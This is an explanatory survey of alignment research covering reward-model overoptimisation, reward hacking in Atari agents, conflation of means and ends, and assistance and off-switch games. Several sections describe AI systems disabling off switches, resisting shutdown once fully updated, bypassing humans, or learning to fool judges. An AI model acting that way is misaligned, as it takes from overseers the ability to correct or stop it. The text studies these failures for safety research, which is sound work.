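This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Comparisons are easier to interpret than everyday behaviour because the developers know exactly which options the person had. But raters' habits affect the scores as much as their values do. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the longer one about 0.41 points higher.

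The developers then train the language model with the same kind of trade-off as in Goldilocks' Law, maximising

E[r(y)] − κ × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the new one, and a smaller κ means more optimisation pressure. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/κ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Gans (2026) calls this exponential tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

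Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the long answer and the short one. With κ at 1, the trained model gives the long answer 60% of the time, just as the raters would. With κ at 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the long answer 98% of the time even though the raters only slightly preferred it. Gans shows that this kind of training improves answers when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but can otherwise amplify errors in the learned reward.

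Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. When they generated several answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the large model's score roughly followed the curve

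d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, and a and b are positive constants estimated from the data. The score peaks when d is a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of training against imperfect scores, and argue that it gets worse as models become more capable. Strong optimisation leads a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. The model then tends to learn to look good to whoever is judging it, and seldom collapses in an obvious way.

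Replacing people with an AI judge does not solve the problem, because the judge has blind spots too. Developers can keep retraining the judge on the model's latest answers, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its judge often adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spots.

### How means become ends

Learning values from choices can go wrong even when people choose sensibly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. They may enjoy vegetables more, or they may dislike them and eat them for their health. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream.

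Confusing the two can turn out badly, because an AI that rewards people's means won't necessarily go about things as they do. Marklund and colleagues show this using a Markov decision process with three states, which we can picture as a mountaineering trip where an AI plans a climber's days. At base camp, each day is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that the weather will allow a climb. A day on the slope is unpleasant and worth −1. A day on the summit is worth 100, and then the climber has to return to camp. The AI can also keep the climber at camp or on the slope indefinitely.

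Now suppose the AI has learned the right rewards except that it values a day on the slope at 1.

| Plan | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at camp for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Climb whenever possible and go on to the summit | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay on the slope for ever | −1 | 1 |

The AI keeps the climber on the slope forever, which is the worst possible plan. The summit is worth far more, but each visit requires about a hundred days of waiting, while the AI can collect the small reward for the slope every day.

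An AI might learn to reward the slope because people judge a situation partly by what it will lead to. The value of a state, V*, measures how much reward a person can expect from there on if everything goes as well as possible, compared with the long-run average. In this example, being on the slope has a value 97 higher than being at camp, although the day itself is worse. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

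(1 − w) × r + w × V*

where r is the true reward and w, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the mountaineering example, a w of just over 2% is enough to keep the climber on the slope. Their theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the AI will choose the worst plan if the final reward is large enough and the chance to pursue it rare enough.

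Common methods of learning from comparisons can produce much more conflation than that. Suppose people watch pairs of short clips, each showing a single step from the same starting point, and prefer the clip that ends in the more promising position. The standard method assumes that they are comparing only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which means w is 1. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

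Something like this has happened in trained systems. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used human feedback to train agents on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward function rewarded the agent for getting near the top. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window, collecting reward from the learned function without making an arrest.

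Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. An AI that learned to value the first short success might keep producing short successes instead of curing the patient, who would then stop coming. Similarly, if people wanted the AI to shut down and it learned to value steps towards shutdown, it might stay on so that it could keep taking them.

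The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their definition of conflation allows. They say the problem is likely when what people want is hard to reach often and a promising but unrewarding stage on the way there is easy to repeat. An agent that manages someone's business for years would have many opportunities to linger at such a stage, while a chatbot answering one question has few.

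An AI that learns values from behaviour can therefore adopt a human's instrumental goal as its own final goal. The goals on Bostrom's list may be the most likely to be mistaken in this way, because the AI would see people with very different ambitions all working for money, seeking influence and guarding their safety. In Bostrom's argument, an AI seeks resources because it works out that they would help it reach its goal. An AI that mistook means for ends could seek resources without that reasoning, because it had learned the goal from people. It would also have no reason to stop once the resources were no longer useful for anything else.

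Nobody has shown a model learning to value money or power for its own sake in this way. A language model can explain that people mostly want money for what it buys, and that knowledge might carry over into its goals. But the standard formula for learning from comparisons treats everything people choose as rewarding in itself, so it does nothing to preserve the distinction between means and ends.

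Designers can reward progress safely if they use potential shaping, because the agent then loses its bonus for reaching the slope when it leaves, and gains nothing by staying there. But they have to know which rewards are for progress. They could also change the model of human choice to account for expected future rewards, although Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly. Better evidence would also help. Someone who eats vegetables only for their health would choose ice cream if it were just as healthy. An AI that only watched them eat might never see that choice, but it could ask them what they would choose.

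## Assistance games and the off switch

Someone making coffee for themselves does it quickly, which is a poor way to teach a newcomer. To teach, they would explain each step and show where the spare beans are, and the newcomer could ask what the buttons do. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this teaching and questioning because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning as a game that the person and the AI play together. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

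### How the game works

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, which stands for any AI. At each step both players see the state, choose actions and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the human knows these probabilities too. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

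Assistance games put Russell's three principles into mathematical form. A robot that sees people drinking coffee every morning learns that they would like some, rather than starting to want coffee itself.

The reward function has no term for teaching or asking questions, but both players have a reason to do them. A human who spends a minute explaining what they want gets a more useful robot afterwards. A robot that asks a question, like the drone that checked where to deliver the sandwich, can avoid working on the wrong thing.

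In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
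| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human loses 0.02 by making one of each but gains more than 4, because the robot learns from this choice that the preference is weak. In the best solution, the human does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. When the human acted as an expert maximising reward, it went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When the human acted as a teacher, it visited several good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences,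 the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher. The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in both cases, so all of the improvement came from the human's behaviour. The experiment shows how people should teach such a robot, but it did not test whether real people would teach this way.

### Why an uncertain robot would accept being switched off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

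- It can act at once, perhaps by disabling its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. This yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never worse than acting or switching off. To see how much better it is on average, define

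G = P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]  and  L = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

G is the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and L is the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting yields G − L, deferring yields G, and switching off yields 0. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, G and L are both positive and deferring is strictly best.

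*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. By Rob's estimate, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

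The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings that Alice prevents. They have a 40% chance of occurring and would lose her 20 points on average. If the annoyance of being asked would lose Alice more than 8 points, Rob should book without asking.

Rob has a reason to wait only if Alice's answer is related to what she wants. If lightning switched Rob off 40% of the time regardless of U, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to disable the switch.

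### Human mistakes and robot certainty

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. When she answers correctly, deferring is worth 18 on average. When she gets it wrong, she rejects the good bookings and accepts the bad ones, which is worth −8. The expected value is

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This is more than 10 only when e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. In general, deferring beats acting when e is below L/(G + L), so a robot that sees little risk of harm will tolerate few mistakes. In the table below, booking the hotel is always worth 10 on average.

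| What Rob thinks the booking could be worth | Value of deferring if Alice never errs | Error rate at which Rob stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| −90 to 110 | 30.25 | 40% |
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 11.25 | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, Rob has no reason to ask because it has ruled out harm. Rob also has no reason to ask if it is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10, because deferring then yields 10(1 − e), which is at most the 10 it gets by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

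People make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, so a fixed error rate is too crude. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's worth. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random.

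Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. Designers also can't solve the off-switch problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

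### When the robot trusts itself too much

Neth argues that this undermines the point of the off-switch game. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. By the formula above, Rob stops deferring once Alice's error rate passes about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking is worth 40, so Rob could still listen to Alice but would book the hotel regardless of what she said.

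If Rob has good grounds for its confidence, ignoring a 2% chance that she misspoke isn't a failure. But strange initial beliefs can cause trouble. Neth uses another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident that people would like the plan might carry it out without asking. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. If people can send misleading signals, designers have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about those values instead, which is presumably just as hard.

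Neth also questions the decision theory behind the argument for deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an AI's deference to humans with a theorem, which Neth credits to I. J. Good, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible AI should not be certain that it will update correctly.

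These points are weaker against the original game than against realistic versions of it. If Alice never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as acting whatever U is, so even a risk-averse agent should defer. Neth acknowledges that the difficulty with information arises when Rob hears Alice's answer and then makes the decision itself. But a powerful AI might well be in that position, since somebody has to carry out the shutdown and the AI may be able to prevent it.

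Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove an AI safe faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions allow interesting proofs that may not apply to real systems, and little can be proved from weak assumptions that apply widely. Neth rejects the claim that the off-switch theorem guarantees deference, but not teaching an AI as it goes along.

### A mistake in the program

An off switch is meant to work when something else has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single sign error in the robot's reward function can remove its incentive to obey the switch.

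In Carey's example, a robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus in the robot's formula. The robot then believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, so it carries out that plan whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, it carries out the plan when it is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the human can ever gain.

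Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot treats the command as evidence about θ, but its mistaken formula ranks the plan above shutting down for both values of θ. The command can't correct the formula because the robot is certain that the formula is right.

If programmers force the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. But the robot would avoid situations where the switch works if it could. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot switch itself off. If the reward exactly compensated the robot for shutting down, the robot would have no reason to protect the switch and might dismantle it for parts. Carey suggests building a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would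 also need a slight reason to keep the module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward function can satisfy a standard list of five conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards. It proposes a different design, which ranks several reward functions in strict order, with safety above the task, so that the agent considers the task only when choosing between options that are equally good for safety. Such an agent violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because no gain on the task can make up for any loss of safety. A wrong sign in the task reward would matter much less under this design, but a wrong sign in a safety reward could be disastrous.

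### An AI that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model has an important limitation, because the robot can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch. If it had other sources of information about U, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI considers this a fatal problem for the approach. *updated deference* sets out the argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability.

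| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks one and makes it | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue the right goal less efficiently | 0.6 |
| Stays on, watches people until it knows, then makes the right one | 1.0 |

With only the first two options, the AI accepts shutdown. With the third, it resists. Once it has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty averages out, and it maximises a fixed function:

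Σ P(U | all the evidence) × U

An AI that can foresee reaching this point has a reason to protect itself now.

If people want either paperclips or staples, they get more of what they want from an AI that stays on. The danger is that they may want neither. If they see staples piling up and try to switch the AI off, it infers that they must want paperclips. Nothing they do can lead it to infer that both theories are wrong, because it considers only those two.

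*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. Russell gives several replies.

Russell's main reply is that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero, and *Human Compatible* advises them not to do that. This is a good answer to the story about paperclips and staples. But an AI that gives the right values some probability can still settle on the wrong ones if it misreads people's behaviour. The reply also doesn't deal with Carey's example, where the error is in the formula, not the probabilities.

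Russell also argues that staying switched on to watch people is itself an action. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should propose it and let people refuse, just as it would propose booking a hotel. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find anything useful, which can happen well before it is certain. Russell's point holds if the AI thinks a refusal could tell it something new, but an AI that has already drawn its conclusions, rightly or wrongly, won't think so.

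Third, suppose the AI's list leaves out the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%. Russell says that if maximising this function still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would be far better off than without the AI. That is true by arithmetic, but a small error in the function can cause a large loss in the outcome, as the proxy with the thin spike showed. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule we can now write down would end up far from human values.

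Russell objects to the charge that learning values only moves the problem up a level. He argues that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head makes real progress by writing down a correct method for finding it. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he says this helps only with building an AI that never needs correcting, and that if the rule is wrong, the AI won't let anyone fix it.

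Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an AI could form mistaken beliefs about human values that no evidence would change. If it could, its initial uncertainty would protect people only temporarily. Otherwise, an AI that stopped deferring would do so because it had learned what people want.

Spizzirri objects that people's values may not form a utility function at all, and a longer list of utility functions can't answer that objection. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats the assistance game with a single utility function as only a first version, and argues for allowing preferences that leave some options unranked against each other.

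### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, Alice knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

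| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person should agree only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person knows that a request means the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The best AI therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. On version 2.0, the person loses 1 whenever the code is old, with no chance to refuse.

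If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything it knows. They also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. This second result is close to a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's argument.

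Garber and colleagues give examples where an AI defers less as the human learns more, though we might expect the opposite. Letting the two exchange short messages improves the result for the person, but the best way to use the messages may involve the AI deferring less often. Designers who want an AI that always leaves the decision to people may have to accept worse results on average.

Russell is one of the paper's authors, but his replies to Yudkowsky don't address this case. The AI in the file example bypasses the person because it has information they lack. It has no false beliefs about what the person wants.

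### Solving larger games

Even if an assistance game rewards the right behaviour, that behaviour can be hard to compute. The robot must plan while uncertain about θ, and each human action both earns reward and reveals information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the full history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and allowed for imperfect humans, but the games were still small.

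*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger assistance game, in which a human builds a house from blocks in a simple version of the video game Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

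PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that weren't in the training data.

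| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections without special training. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

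This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the designers knew exactly what form a goal could take and had recordings of people building that they could use to model the player. The assistant also had no reason to resist correction in the game.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study what an efficient algorithm can guarantee when a human and an assistant play T rounds and what the human wants can change each round. They measure how far the players' total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. With their algorithms, this shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or roughly as T^(1/2) if the players share a codebook at the start. In both cases, the shortfall per round shrinks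 towards zero as T grows.

If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee is about 0.57 in the long run. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Some games may be much easier. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which few people would do.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) found a class of games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either the first shape, with both new blocks at the side, or the second, with one at the side and one on top.

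Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of b to the person wanting the first shape. If the person puts a block at the side, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b), because someone who wanted the second shape might have done the same. If b is 0.2, the probability rises to at most 1/3. The robot therefore builds the second shape, and the person can't stop it.

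A robot that expects to be taught instead reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, since that could not be misunderstood. It concludes that a block at the side means the first shape, and builds that shape no matter how small b was.

This works because the person can signal either shape without giving anything up. The paperclips and staples game isn't in the class, because the person had to sacrifice 0.02 to send a signal. The result also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational and that the true goal is on the robot's list. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot corrigible because the person can always redirect it to another goal on that list, which is a narrower ability than switching it off.

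### The distance from today's models

Developers of leading language models don't train them by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training on human feedback discourages a model from asking what the user means, because it rewards single responses. They also argue that raters can reward a response that fools them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wants, so the AI gains nothing just by fooling the user. But Garber and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others showing that an AI with private information can still have a reason to tamper with what people see.

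Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models with assistance games instead of human feedback. To do that, developers would need a model of how people behave in long conversations and a way to represent everything they might want. According to the article on Russell and Yudkowsky, another difficulty is that ordinary training adjusts a network until it scores well and has no obvious way to represent uncertainty about human values. Russell answers that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people program directly. AssistanceZero is a small example of this combination, since its designers programmed the search and trained the network.

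Current models can still ask questions and accept shutdown. Most of them complied in the shutdown tests once the instructions were clear enough, but they did so because of how developers had trained them to treat instructions. Nobody had shown that the models were considering what they might learn from a person's decision, so the off-switch theorem gives no assurance that they would comply in other situations.
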